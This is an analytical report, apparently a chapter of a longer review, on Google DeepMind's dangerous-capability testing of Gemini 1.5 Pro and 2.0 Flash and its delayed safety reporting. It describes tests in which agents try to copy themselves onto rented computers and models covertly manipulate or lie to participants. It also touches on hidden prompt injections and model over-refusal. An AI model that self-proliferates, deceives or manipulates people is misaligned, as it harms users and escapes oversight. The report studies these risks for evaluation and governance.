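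Phuong described two other ways to measure partial progress. In one, a person helps the agent by choosing the best of several options it proposes. In the other, the testers record a human solving the task and measure the probability the agent assigns to the human's actions. Together with milestones, these methods give an estimate, in bits, of how much help the agent needs. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so an agent with a 1 per cent chance of success needs between six and seven bits. Researchers hope this number will fall fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so that they can predict when a model will succeed without help. Neither Phuong's talk nor Mowshowitz's review includes such an estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

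### Offensive cybersecurity

In the hacking tests, an agent has to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The testers gave Gemini 1.0 access to a Bash shell, a program for controlling a computer with typed commands. Success is easy to judge because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't.

Google DeepMind used three sets of challenges. Google graded their difficulty in its later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025):

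| Set of challenges | Origin | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Published by outside researchers | Easy, at the level of a college student |
| In-house set | Written at Google DeepMind | Medium, at the level of a graduate student |
| Hack The Box | Taken from outside the company | Hard, at the level of an experienced professional |

The sets also differ in realism. Phuong said that the challenges were toy examples, designed mainly to entertain people and improve their skills, and that most of those available were easy. Google DeepMind lacked a set of very difficult ones.

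Gemini 1.0 Ultra could solve various entry-level challenges that required a few tactical moves. All the 1.0 models struggled when they had to explore a system and plan over a longer period. Mowshowitz reports that Google found nothing worrying for Gemini 1.5 Pro. His review doesn't give the number of challenges solved in each set. A total would mean little without that breakdown, because it could rise sharply from easy challenges alone and would hardly change if the model solved its first hard one.

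Scores also depend on how many attempts the agent gets. For Gemini 2.5, Google counted a challenge as solved if the agent found the flag in at least one of several attempts, usually ten or more. This rule is sensible for hacking because an attacker can often try again, but it produces higher scores than averaging success across attempts. Scores from different generations can be soundly compared only if the testers used the same rule and a similar number of attempts for both.

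### Code vulnerability detection

An attacker can also look for weaknesses by reading a program's source code. Google tested this separately from hacking a live system because the model only has to recognise a flaw in the code, not exploit it.

Google tested Gemini 1.0 on two tasks of this kind. In one, the model read the source code of individual functions, which are small units of a program, and judged whether they contained a vulnerability. In the other, it had to identify security patches, which are code changes that fix vulnerabilities. A patch can reveal the vulnerability it fixes, which helps an attacker target people who have not yet installed it. Google measured accuracy on both tasks and called the 1.0 models' results "notably low".

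Mowshowitz again reports nothing worrying for Gemini 1.5 Pro. He gives no accuracy figure, so it is unclear whether the model had improved. If Google kept the earlier design, the test also made no use of the model's long context window. Some vulnerabilities are visible only to a reader who can see the way many functions work together, and Mowshowitz mentions elsewhere in his review that 1.5 Pro could answer questions about a 746,000-token codebase.

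In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a survey of how AI companies test their models, Stein-Perlman considered both cyber tests and the self-proliferation tasks reasonable. He called this part of the survey shallow because he had relied on the companies' reports and had not looked at particular tasks.

### CBRN knowledge

The CBRN tests were the least developed of the five. Google DeepMind was still working on them when it published the March 2024 paper, and the best public description is the one in the Gemini 1.0 report. Google used three methods:

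- For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it put 50 adversarial questions in each domain to the models. Experts then rated the responses, for example on how accurate they were and how far a non-expert could act on them.
- For the same three domains, it also used multiple-choice questions that tested knowledge.
- For chemical risks, it used more than 360 closed-ended questions about the hazards of chemicals, which it graded without human raters.

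A multiple-choice score measures a model's knowledge, including much that is useful for safety, since people who handle dangerous chemicals need to know their hazards. The expert ratings come closer to measuring danger because they take into account whether someone could use the response. But they also depend on whether the model answers. A refusal gives a non-expert nothing to act on, so a low rating may reflect safety training rather than a lack of knowledge.

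The tests had no single pass mark. Google concluded from the tests on Gemini 1.0 that the models were unlikely to provide CBRN information that would lead to catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz also reports nothing worrying for Gemini 1.5 Pro, under the heading of CBRN "knowledge". Stein-Perlman likewise described Google DeepMind's CBRN tests as knowledge-based, and noted that the company had graded performance from 0 to 4 on all its dangerous capability evaluations except CBRN.

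The finding for Gemini 1.5 Pro is a judgement by Google's testers. Outsiders can't check it because the published results don't include how many questions the model answered correctly, how the experts rated its responses, or whether either measure had improved since Gemini 1.0.

### Persuasion

The persuasion tests are the only ones of the five that measure a model's effect on people. The participant who talks to the model may not know its goal. There are four versions:

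| Test | What the model tries to do | Gemini 1.5 Pro's result |
|---|---|---|
| Charm offensive | Make a good impression and win the participant's trust; the participant rates it at the end | Solid progress |
| Hidden agenda | Manipulate the participant covertly, for example into following a suspicious link | Below Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Web of lies | Convince the participant of something false and keep the lie going | Below Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
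| Money talks | Openly persuade the participant to act against their own interest, for example by giving money to charity | Below Gemini 1.0 Ultra |

The results are surprising because Gemini 1.5 Pro was better than 1.0 Ultra at most other things. Mowshowitz thought the charm test measured something very close to general capabilities, which would explain the progress on it. He was curious why the model had not done better on the other three tests.

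Chance may explain why 1.5 Pro scored lower than Ultra on persuasion. People differ widely in how trusting or generous they are, so detecting a small difference between two models takes a large number of participants. The published results don't include the number of participants, the size of the differences or the margins of error, so nobody can tell whether 1.5 Pro was really less persuasive. Safety training is another possible explanation, because a model that is less willing to deceive could score lower on tests that require lying or manipulation. But that would not explain 1.5 Pro's result on Money Talks, which doesn't require deception.

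Phuong's account is compatible with Mowshowitz's, since she mentioned gains of 10 per cent on only "some" of the persuasion measures. Both accounts suggest that persuasion improved less than the other capabilities. If the lower scores are real, general benchmarks can't replace these tests, because a model can be more capable overall and still be worse at deceiving or persuading people.

Google called the persuasion results for Gemini 1.0 mixed. The models had deceived or influenced participants in some cases, so a score below Gemini 1.0 Ultra's does not show that Gemini 1.5 Pro was unable to manipulate people.

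### Testing by outside groups

Google also paid a small number of independent groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro. The groups had expertise in areas such as cybersecurity, CBRN risks and effects on society, and included academics, civil society organisations and companies. They had access to a February 2024 version of the model for several weeks, through a chat window and an API. Some worked full-time, and others worked one to three days a week.

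The groups decided for themselves what to test and how. Some probed the model by hand and described what they saw, while others built automated tests and reported numbers. They could turn the safety filters down or off. They had "black-box" access, so they could study the model's responses but not its internal workings.

Each group chose its own methods and wrote its own report, and Google DeepMind then rated the severity of the findings. Google described the rating process more fully for Gemini 2.5, when the groups also handed over their prompts and the model's responses. Google's experts read these transcripts and rated them according to the company's internal harm frameworks and safety policies.

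According to Mowshowitz, the CBRN testers found nothing important. The cyber testers found some gains in capability, which were judged marginal. Other groups raised concerns about representational harms, where a model works less well for some groups of people or reinforces stereotypes about them. Outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro later reported a marked increase in ability over Gemini 1.5 Pro. This offers some support for the cyber finding, since it puts the older model well short of what Google's models could do a year later.

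In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a May 2024 post, Stein-Perlman criticized Google for sharing only a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety training in place and for not letting the testers fine-tune it. The model could therefore still refuse requests even with the filters off, and a refusal doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. Stein-Perlman wanted evaluators to have deeper access than ordinary users, because if they failed to draw out a dangerous capability, that would be better evidence that users would fail too. The access was still better than for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had shared with the filters on.

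He also distinguished outside red-teaming from outside evaluation. He said that in red-teaming, several experts on a subject each spend about ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, while in an evaluation, a team that specialises in drawing out a model's capabilities runs standard tests that it may have spent 10,000 hours developing. The outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to fall between the two. The groups had several weeks, much longer than ten hours, but they had a limited version of the model, and Google published only high-level results.

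In his survey of company practices, Stein-Perlman ranked Google DeepMind first overall for dangerous capability testing, ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. He ranked it best of the three at sharing its methods and results, but last at giving outside evaluators access before deployment.

Stein-Perlman counts the testing as pre-deployment, but Google first released Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. If the outside groups spent several weeks testing a February version, at least part of their work probably came after that release, though before the wider launch in the spring. By May, Google had improved the model at skills that matter for hacking and autonomous tasks, so the outside findings may not hold for the later version.

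### The UK AI Safety Institute

Stein-Perlman wrote that the outside groups given access to Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro "apparently" included the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers such as help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The institute grew out of a task force set up in 2023, when Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the British government test their models before release.

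There is no public confirmation that the institute tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, but there is better evidence for the older Gemini Ultra. Three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said it had found no significant risks that were not already known. *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (TIME, 2025) reports that the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their public launch. Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for three, but Gemini 1.5 Pro could be another.

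The question is hard to settle because, according to TIME, UK AISI often doesn't publish its test results or disclose whether companies have acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The institute did report "real engagement from the leading companies" with its testing before deployment, and promised to share more in due course.

The government's access was also limited. It first asked the companies for their models' weights, which would have allowed a deeper examination, but they refused. Officials dropped the request once they realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. In return for working on the companies' own computers, the government got the companies to agree not to log the tests, because some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them.

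## How far the Gemini 1.5 results can be read against the thresholds

Version 1.0 of the Framework does not assign tests to its seven CCLs, so the table pairs them by subject.

| CCL in version 1.0 | Tests that bear on it | Main gap between test and CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level 1 | Self-proliferation | The tasks cover separate skills, not the whole course from earning money to running copies on rented computers |
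| Bio amateur enablement level 1 | CBRN knowledge | The tests measure what the model knows, not how much better a non-expert does with its help |
| Bio expert enablement level 1 | CBRN knowledge | Questions with known answers are weak evidence about new threats |
| Cyber autonomy level 1 | Offensive cybersecurity, code vulnerability detection | The challenges are exercises, not attacks on real organisations |
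| Cyber enablement level 1 | Offensive cybersecurity, code vulnerability detection | The agent works alone, while the CCL concerns an amateur using the model |
| Machine learning R&D level 1 | None listed | No result |
| Machine learning R&D level 2 | None listed | No result |
| No CCL | Persuasion | No threshold |

The tests match the thresholds most closely on autonomy. An agent that can open accounts, raise money and run software has many of the skills it would need to keep copies of itself running. But the most detailed published finding on Gemini 1.5 Pro, its 56 per cent success rate on milestones, concerns self-proliferation, which Google DeepMind researcher Phuong called "perhaps one of the less likely threat models".

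The hacking tests fit the cyber autonomy threshold better than the cyber enablement threshold. An agent that gets stuck halfway through a challenge fails the test, but an amateur working with the same model might supply the missing step or ask a better question.

For biosecurity, the most direct test would compare people who have the model with people who don't. Phuong described an OpenAI study that did this by having two groups plan a biological attack, only one of which had access to a language model. Biology experts judged that group's plan slightly better. Google's CBRN tests instead put questions to the model alone. They also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear knowledge, for which version 1.0 had no CCL, so only part of the CBRN result applies to any threshold.

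The largest gap is the lack of machine learning tests. Google DeepMind wrote that a model at the second machine learning level could let anyone with enough computing power quickly surpass the capabilities in all the other CCLs. Phuong's team had some relevant tasks, such as simple training runs, and Google may have run them on 1.5 Pro as part of the self-proliferation set. No separate results for these tasks are public, and the tasks are far easier than tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

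This gap may matter less than it seems, because an AI company can see whether a model is speeding up the company's research. Google DeepMind made this argument in version 3.0 of the Framework and said it might use its own rate of progress as evidence. Nobody needed a special test in May 2024 to know that Gemini 1.5 Pro had not automated the company's research. But outsiders can't observe the company's rate of progress, so they have to rely on the company to report it.

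Phuong called the link between the tests and the threat models "very rough". She sorted her team's tests into four main categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. None of the four is biological, although two of the seven CCLs are. She also said the tests were not "at threshold", meaning that a model passing them would not by itself justify drastic action. She said Google DeepMind needed tests that would convince others to act.

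Because these tests are much easier than the real tasks, a model that fails them is probably far from the CCL, provided that the testers got the best out of it. A model that passes could be just short of the CCL or a long way from it. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed none of the self-proliferation tasks end to end, which is evidence that it was far from the CCL. For hacking, code vulnerabilities and CBRN, Google reported only that it found nothing worrying. That could mean that the model failed easy tests, or that it passed tests the testers thought too easy to matter.

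### Weak capabilities and alert thresholds

A finding that a model has no strong dangerous capability describes the model on the day of the test. An alert threshold also has to allow for how much more capable models will become before the next test. A model can therefore have no strong dangerous capability and still be above the alert threshold.

Phuong's figures show how much depends on the size of that allowance. Suppose a score of 80 out of 100 on some test corresponds to a CCL, and Google wants to leave room for one more gain of each kind she reported, 20 per cent from a new model and 30 per cent from deliberate effort. The alert threshold has to be 30 if the percentages are points on the scale, or about 51 if they are relative gains (51 × 1.2 × 1.3 ≈ 80). A model that scores 40 triggers an alert in the first case but not in the second, and in both cases the testers could fairly report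 that they had found nothing worrying.

Google DeepMind left numerical alert thresholds for later in version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, so readers could not check how far Gemini 1.5 Pro was from an alert, let alone from a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

Google later published comparisons of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a main result for each risk domain and a decision on whether the model reached the CCL. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges in one hard set but solved none of the 13 in a second set from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. Readers who disagree can see some of the evidence for that judgement.

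The standard for reaching a threshold can change between models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. Google then revised its method to give more weight to the real-world harm a model might add. Gemini 3 Pro later outscored Deep Think on a benchmark about cloning, a standard laboratory technique in biology, yet Google placed it below the CBRN alert threshold. The revision may well be an improvement, but it means Google did not judge the two models by the same standard.

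An alert threshold is not always a score. Google DeepMind said in version 3.1 that thresholds may also draw on expert assessments and other information. Publishing every Gemini 1.5 score would have helped readers a good deal, but they would still have needed the company's reasoning to tell where the model stood relative to a CCL.

### What a reader would need

Readers would need a human baseline as well as the pass marks, because Google DeepMind defined several of the version 1.0 thresholds by comparison with people or other tools, for example with what an amateur could otherwise do or what human researchers cost. Without a baseline, the 56 per cent figure is hard to interpret. The agent was well short of competent people if they pass nearly all the self-proliferation milestones, but closer than it looks if many people also fail because websites block new accounts. *The Gemini 1.5 Report*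 gives no human baselines, but Google may have included them in its technical report.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google did describe baselines. Experts tried to extract help with detailed CBRN scenarios and compared the help they got with a summary of what the internet alone would provide. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared how well novices did laboratory work with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a control group that had only the internet. A trial like this is much more direct evidence about the bio amateur threshold than a score on a set of questions.

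Tests with too few attempts can also miss a low success rate that matters in practice. Cyber autonomy level 1 concerns opportunistic attacks, in which the attacker doesn't care which organisation falls victim. If someone aimed an agent with a 1 per cent success rate at 1,000 poorly defended organisations, it would break into about ten. Testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that agent succeed at least once. Mowshowitz's review does not give the number of attempts for 1.5 Pro, so it is unclear whether Google could have detected a success rate that low.

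The evidence suggests that Google made only a modest effort to draw out the model's abilities. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind listed better elicitation (getting a model to perform at its best) as future work, so that it would not underestimate its models. Two months later, Phuong said that her team had "recently" started on it. The May results probably came before most of that work. If so, they understated what 1.5 Pro could do, perhaps by as much as the 30 per cent that her team gained within weeks.

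An attacker could have elicited more capability from Gemini 1.5 than Google's evaluations did. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind acknowledged that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk, and concluded that its evaluations have to be conservative. The published Gemini 1.5 results don't show whether Google made any such allowance.

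The outside testers' own reports are the last missing item. Google rated the severity of their findings, so it was probably Google that described the gains in cyber capability as marginal in the published summary. The testers may have agreed, but readers can't tell without their reports. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that two years later the company still had not said when outside experts would take part, what role they would have or what information they would receive.

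Of these items, only the pass marks were certainly unavailable outside Google. The technical report may contain some of the others, but even a reader who had all of the others would lack the thresholds to compare them with.

### Which versions Google tested

Testing 1.5 Pro only on text limits the results more in some areas than in others. It matters little for the vulnerability tests, because source code is text. But a novice in a laboratory could show the model a photograph of a failed experiment, and an agent that can see a web page may get past an obstacle that would stop an agent given only a list of the page's elements.

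It is unclear whether Google ran dangerous capability tests on 1.5 Flash, but there is a reasonable argument that it didn't need to. Google had distilled Flash from 1.5 Pro, and Vinyals, in the message Mowshowitz quotes, described Flash as roughly equal to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google had already tested 1.5 Pro and 1.0 Ultra, so Flash was unlikely to have a dangerous capability that neither of them had.

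The argument has two weak points. 1.5 Pro scored below the older Ultra on three of the four persuasion tests, so general ability did not predict those results. Flash was also faster and cheaper, so an attacker could make more attempts on the same budget. When models complete a task only occasionally, a slightly weaker model that can be run many more times may be more dangerous.

Google released an update to 1.5 Pro in September 2024, about four months after publishing the May results. If the company kept fine-tuning the model over the summer, its three-month aim implied another round of tests by about August. It is also not established whether Google tested the September version. In her July talk, Phuong said her team regularly tested frontier Gemini models, which suggests that testing had not stopped, but she didn't name the versions.

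Skipping a round of testing would not have broken a promise, but Google could have shown whether it did so by publishing a dated list of the versions it had tested and the areas covered. The list would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker. Version 3.1 of the framework has clearer rules for such cases. Under it, Google DeepMind checks new versions of its frontier models for gains in capability and may now apply the same check to models that are not at the frontier. This provision could cover a model like 1.5 Flash, but the company can choose whether to run the check.

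### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz went through Google's list of safety steps and asked "Where are the results?" about each of three: red-teaming, outside evaluations and assurance evaluations. He still concluded that the testing process seemed "robust" and said he was happy with what Google had done.

His complaint is partly about where Google put its findings. Later in the review he reports findings from both the assurance tests and the outside groups, so Google had not withheld everything. But those findings are brief, and after two sentences on what the outside groups found about CBRN and cyber risks, he remarks that this seems to be all there is.

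His favourable verdict depends on the openly stated premise that people already knew a good deal about similar models. He considered 1.5 Pro about as capable as GPT-4 and its rivals. In his view, such models gave marginal help with almost any activity, but not to an alarming degree. Google's results matched what he expected, so he didn't need much detail to believe them.

That is sound reasoning about whether it was safe to release Gemini 1.5 Pro. Millions of people had used comparable models for a year or more, and they would probably have noticed a severe danger common to all of them. But this reasoning doesn't support any particular estimate of how far the model was from a CCL, and it works only for a model that has well-studied equals. When a company releases a model that is ahead of the rest, readers have no such experience to draw on and depend much more on the published tests. Mowshowitz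 himself wrote that the question was how things would change as capabilities advanced.

He also found a step missing from Google's process. A company, he argued, should predict what a model will be able to do before assessing its likely impact, so that it can be alarmed if the prediction turns out much too low. Publishing the prediction would also help outsiders. If Google had forecast a 30 per cent success rate on milestones, the actual rate of 56 per cent would have been a warning even without a pass mark, whereas a forecast of 70 per cent would have made it reassuring.

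Phuong said that Google DeepMind had sought broader forecasts in late 2023 by asking superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, when frontier models would reach certain critical capability levels. Their forecasts for some levels were as early as 2025 or 2027. Because those dates were so close, it mattered in practice how far Gemini 1.5 Pro was from each threshold, even if the model itself was harmless.

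### The persuasion gap

Google tested 1.5 Pro for persuasion but set no persuasion threshold. Mowshowitz found this curious and presumed it was an oversight that Google would correct.

Google may have deliberately left persuasion out of the thresholds. AI research, autonomous action, cyberattacks and perhaps CBRN weapons seem more likely than persuasion to lead to extreme harm, especially over the next few years, so a safety team with limited time has good reason to start with them. Persuasion usually works slowly and on one person at a time, and people can learn to distrust a source. It is also hard to say where ordinary influence, such as advertising or political argument, becomes a severe risk.

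But a popular chatbot talks to a great many people, so small effects can add up. Phuong named radicalisation, large-scale social engineering and interference in elections among the ways AI might cause serious harm, though she called these more speculative. Persuasion can also contribute to harms that already had thresholds. Many cyberattacks begin with a deceptive message, and one of the self-proliferation tasks involved soliciting donations. On balance, the low priority was defensible in May 2024, but it meant that version 1.0 would not have required any response even if 1.5 Pro had scored far above Ultra on all four persuasion tests.

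Google DeepMind (2025) announced a CCL for harmful manipulation with version 3.0 of the Framework on 22 September 2025, ending a gap of sixteen months. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind marked the threshold as exploratory and said that research on the subject was at an early stage. It recommended only moderate security for models at this level, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. The case for giving persuasion a low priority therefore still influenced the choice of safeguards.

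Two months later, Google applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro. The model was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and it did not reach the alert thresholds. This resembles the 2024 finding that a more capable model is not necessarily more persuasive. The later result is much easier to use because it includes comparisons with a non-AI baseline and a threshold, while the published findings on Gemini 1.5 Pro compare it only with another Gemini model.

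The methods have developed as well. In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers randomly assigned participants to a non-AI baseline or to one of two AI conditions, which differed in whether the researchers explicitly steered the model. They measured participants' attitudes before the assignment and again afterwards, along with behaviour. Random assignment lets them separate the model's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. They also measured propensity, or how readily a model manipulates people, separately from how well the manipulation works. That distinction would have helped interpret Gemini 1.5 Pro's lower scores, which could reflect either less skill at deception or a lower propensity for it.

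Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed at the end of July. It keeps the manipulation CCL, which is still exploratory, with a somewhat higher recommended level of security. It also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but less than severe. Google DeepMind set one for CBRN and one for a model's ability to evade oversight, but none for manipulation, where moderate harm to many people may be the most likely outcome.

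Manipulation now takes up a large part of Google's safety reporting. The chapter on misuse risks in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about fifteen pages on it, more than on either CBRN or cybersecurity. These pages include an assessment against the CCL and sections on elicitation and independent outside testing.

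## The release of Gemini 2.0 Flash and its late model card

Google published much less about the dangerous capabilities of its next generation of models. Hassabis's announcement of the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024 had a section on safety but no test results. He wrote that Google was taking an "exploratory and gradual approach" to AI agents, with risk assessments, assurance evaluations, and help from trusted testers and outside experts. An internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Committee, had helped identify potential risks.

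Most of the measures Hassabis described concerned particular products. Google was training the model behind Project Mariner, a prototype agent that operates a web browser, to prioritize the user's instructions over malicious ones hidden in websites or emails. It had added privacy controls to Project Astra, a prototype assistant for phones and glasses. It had also automated more of its red-teaming, using Gemini 2.0 to generate new tests and training data as well as detect risks. Hassabis did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind had published nearly seven months earlier.

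### From experiment to general availability

Google dropped the "experimental" label from Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Gemini app on 30 January 2025, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 2.0 Flash is finally ready for prime time* (2025). It made the model generally available to developers on 5 February. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.0* that the model now had stronger performance, simpler pricing and higher rate limits. The higher limits allowed developers to send more requests and so use the model on a larger scale.

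Google's main announcement that day included two paragraphs about safety. Google said it had trained the 2.0 models with a method in which Gemini criticises its own responses, and that this had made them better at handling sensitive prompts. It said it was also using automated red-teaming to look for security weaknesses, including vulnerability to the hidden instructions Hassabis had described. Google DeepMind had published version 2.0 of the Framework the day before, but Google did not mention it or report any dangerous capability results in the announcement.

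On the same day, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which it called its strongest model so far for coding and complex prompts. Developers and Gemini Advanced subscribers could use it immediately. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of these documents, has no card for 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that Google released it only as an experimental model. A model labeled experimental may therefore get no card at all, rather than a late one, even when it is one of Google's most capable models and people can already use it.

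The missing model cards became news in early April because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without one. By then, Gemini 2.0 Flash had been generally available for about eight weeks, also without a card.

### What the card contains

Google DeepMind published its six-page *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) on 15 April, 125 days after the model's experimental release. The card describes the model's training data, hardware, benchmark scores, intended uses and safety testing. It lists several kinds of evaluation that the company ran before release: automated tests during training, red-teaming by people and by software, assurance evaluations, and evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework.

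Google DeepMind gave no further information about the Framework evaluations. Readers can't tell which tests it ran, how the model scored, or whether the model reached an alert threshold or a CCL. One sentence would have settled the last point. *Gemini 2.5*, for example, states that 2.5 Pro had not reached any CCL.

Google's silence about safeguards is only weak evidence that 2.0 Flash had not reached a CCL. Version 2.0 of the Framework requires an approved safety case before a model at a misuse CCL becomes generally available, and Google would probably have mentioned safeguards if it had prepared one, but it doesn't have to publish safety cases. The silence is even weaker evidence that the model had not reached an alert threshold, because a model can trigger an alert without needing a safety case.

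The timing of the tests is also uncertain. The card links to version 2.0 of the Framework, which came out 55 days after the experimental release. Google DeepMind may have tested the model in 2024 under version 1.0 and linked to the current document. Or it may have tested the updated model shortly before general availability, in which case "prior to release" refers to the later date, and the public had already been using an earlier version for weeks. The two versions of the Framework set different thresholds, so even if Google DeepMind had published the scores, readers would need to know which version it applied to interpret them.

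It is also unclear who saw the results. Google DeepMind wrote that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed data from the assurance evaluations and made the release decisions. For Gemini 1.5, assurance evaluations had included the dangerous capability tests. The 2.0 Flash card lists the Framework evaluations separately and describes assurance evaluations as tests of the model's behaviour, for example under Google's content policies. The council may well have considered both, but the card mentions only the assurance data in connection with the release decisions.

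The card does contain results for content safety. They come from automated tests and are differences from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, an updated version of the older model:

| Automated test | Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, in percentage points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −1.0 | Fewer violations |
| Safety in several languages | −1.0 | Fewer violations |
| Safety of text responses to images | +1.5 | More violations |
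| Tone of refusals | +1.5 | Better tone |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | No change | No change |

These figures are hard to interpret because Google DeepMind didn't give the underlying violation rates. A fall of one percentage point would halve violations if the rate had been 2 per cent, but would cut them by only a twentieth if it had been 20 per cent. Google DeepMind described the increase for images as a small regression and said that violation rates remained low. It published no results from human red-teaming.

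The main safety limitations listed in the model card were that the model refused too much and could sound "preachy". The card gave "Do I sound Italian?" as an example of a harmless question that the model might refuse.

Google DeepMind also promised in the card to publish one detailed technical report for each model family, and additional reports on dangerous capability evaluations "at regular cadences". The second promise went beyond the Framework, which didn't require the company to publish results. But "regular" could mean every three months or every year, and Google DeepMind didn't tie the reports to releases. A report on a fixed schedule can cover several models at once, including unreleased ones, but it can also arrive long after people have started using a model.

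A week later, Google described its reporting in more general terms to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects company reports to monitor how companies apply the G7 code of conduct. Google (2025) said that it evaluates models for risks such as self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity and persuasion, and that it publishes the results of its safety evaluations in technical reports and model cards. It gave the Gemini 1.5 technical report as an example. Of its safety evaluation results for 2.0 Flash, the model card included only those on content safety.

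The OECD filing is also better evidence than press reports that Google accepted the G7 code. One of the questions was how companies reflect significant new releases in their documentation. Google answered by citing its annual progress reports on responsible AI, which describe its work across many products and do not replace a report on each model.

### Was a new round of testing due?

When Google released the experimental 2.0 Flash, version 1.0 of the Framework was in force. It set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google had last published dangerous capability results for a Gemini model with 1.5 Pro.

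Outsiders can't check the compute condition, because Google did not disclose how much computing power it used for either model. 2.0 Flash ran at twice the speed of 1.5 Pro, which may suggest a smaller model, but effective compute also includes gains from better training methods. Google DeepMind reported new optimisation methods and "substantial improvements in training stability and computational efficiency", but did not quantify them.

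Benchmark scores are a rough substitute. 2.0 Flash did better than 1.5 Pro on ten of the thirteen benchmarks in the card and worse on three, and the size of the difference varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenMath | Competition-level mathematics, with unpublished problems | 52.0% | 63.5% |
| MMMU | College-level questions that involve images | 65.9% | 71.7% |
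| SimpleQA | Factual knowledge without a search engine | 24.9% | 29.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Experts' questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 59.1% | 60.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing programs in Python | 34.2% | 34.5% |
| MRCR | Use of information in very long inputs | 82.6% | 70.5% |

The small gains are in the subjects closest to the CBRN and cyber thresholds. A model that scores one point higher on science questions and 0.3 points higher on programming is unlikely to be far more dangerous in either domain, at least when it answers questions without tools. On these figures alone, someone could reasonably have relied on the safety buffer from the earlier tests.

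However, none of the thirteen benchmarks measures how well a model works as an agent, the ability that Google advertised most. Hassabis presented Gemini 2.0 as a model for "the agentic era" and described improvements in planning, tool use and following complex instructions. Project Mariner, the browser agent built on Gemini 2.0, scored 83.5 per cent on WebVoyager, a benchmark of end-to-end tasks on real websites.

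That result matters because Gemini 1.5 Pro had failed to complete any self-proliferation task from start to finish, and several of those tasks required it to use websites. An agent that completes most ordinary web tasks has overcome some of the obstacles that may have stopped 1.5 Pro, so the earlier results were weak evidence of what Gemini 2.0 could do. However, booking or finding something online is much easier than setting up an independent copy of a model, and Hassabis doesn't specify which Gemini 2.0 model Mariner used.

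The fine-tuning condition also suggests that a new round of testing was due. Google DeepMind says the model's training data ends in June 2024, so this model cannot have been part of the testing that Google reported in May. Nearly seven months passed between that report and the experimental release. Version 1.0 refers to three months of progress, not three calendar months, and Google may have tested other versions in the meantime. Still, a new generation with new training methods and new agent skills very probably represented more than three months of fine-tuning progress.

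A new round of evaluations was therefore probably due by December 2024. The card mentions Framework evaluations, which suggests that Google DeepMind did carry out a round, though perhaps not before the experimental release, so on the available evidence the failure was in reporting.

### The dispute over late reporting

Most of the criticism concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 and presented as the best model on the market. Within days, Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Google had published no safety report, and its announcement didn't contain the word "safety". Transformer argued that without regulation, transparency is the only way to enforce good practice, and that nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model at all.

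Nolan and Kahn made the same charge in *Fortune* on 9 April, and quoted Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. Bankston said that if companies could not meet even their basic transparency commitments, they were "clearly releasing models too quickly". He wanted lawmakers to impose requirements that companies couldn't avoid.

Google published a model card for 2.5 Pro on 16 April, a day after the one for 2.0 Flash. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Bankston called the documentation "meager". He thought results might be missing because Google had not finished its safety testing, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding them until a model was available to all users. He also worried about the plan to publish a full report only once per model family, because fine-tuned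 versions of a model can behave very differently from the original.

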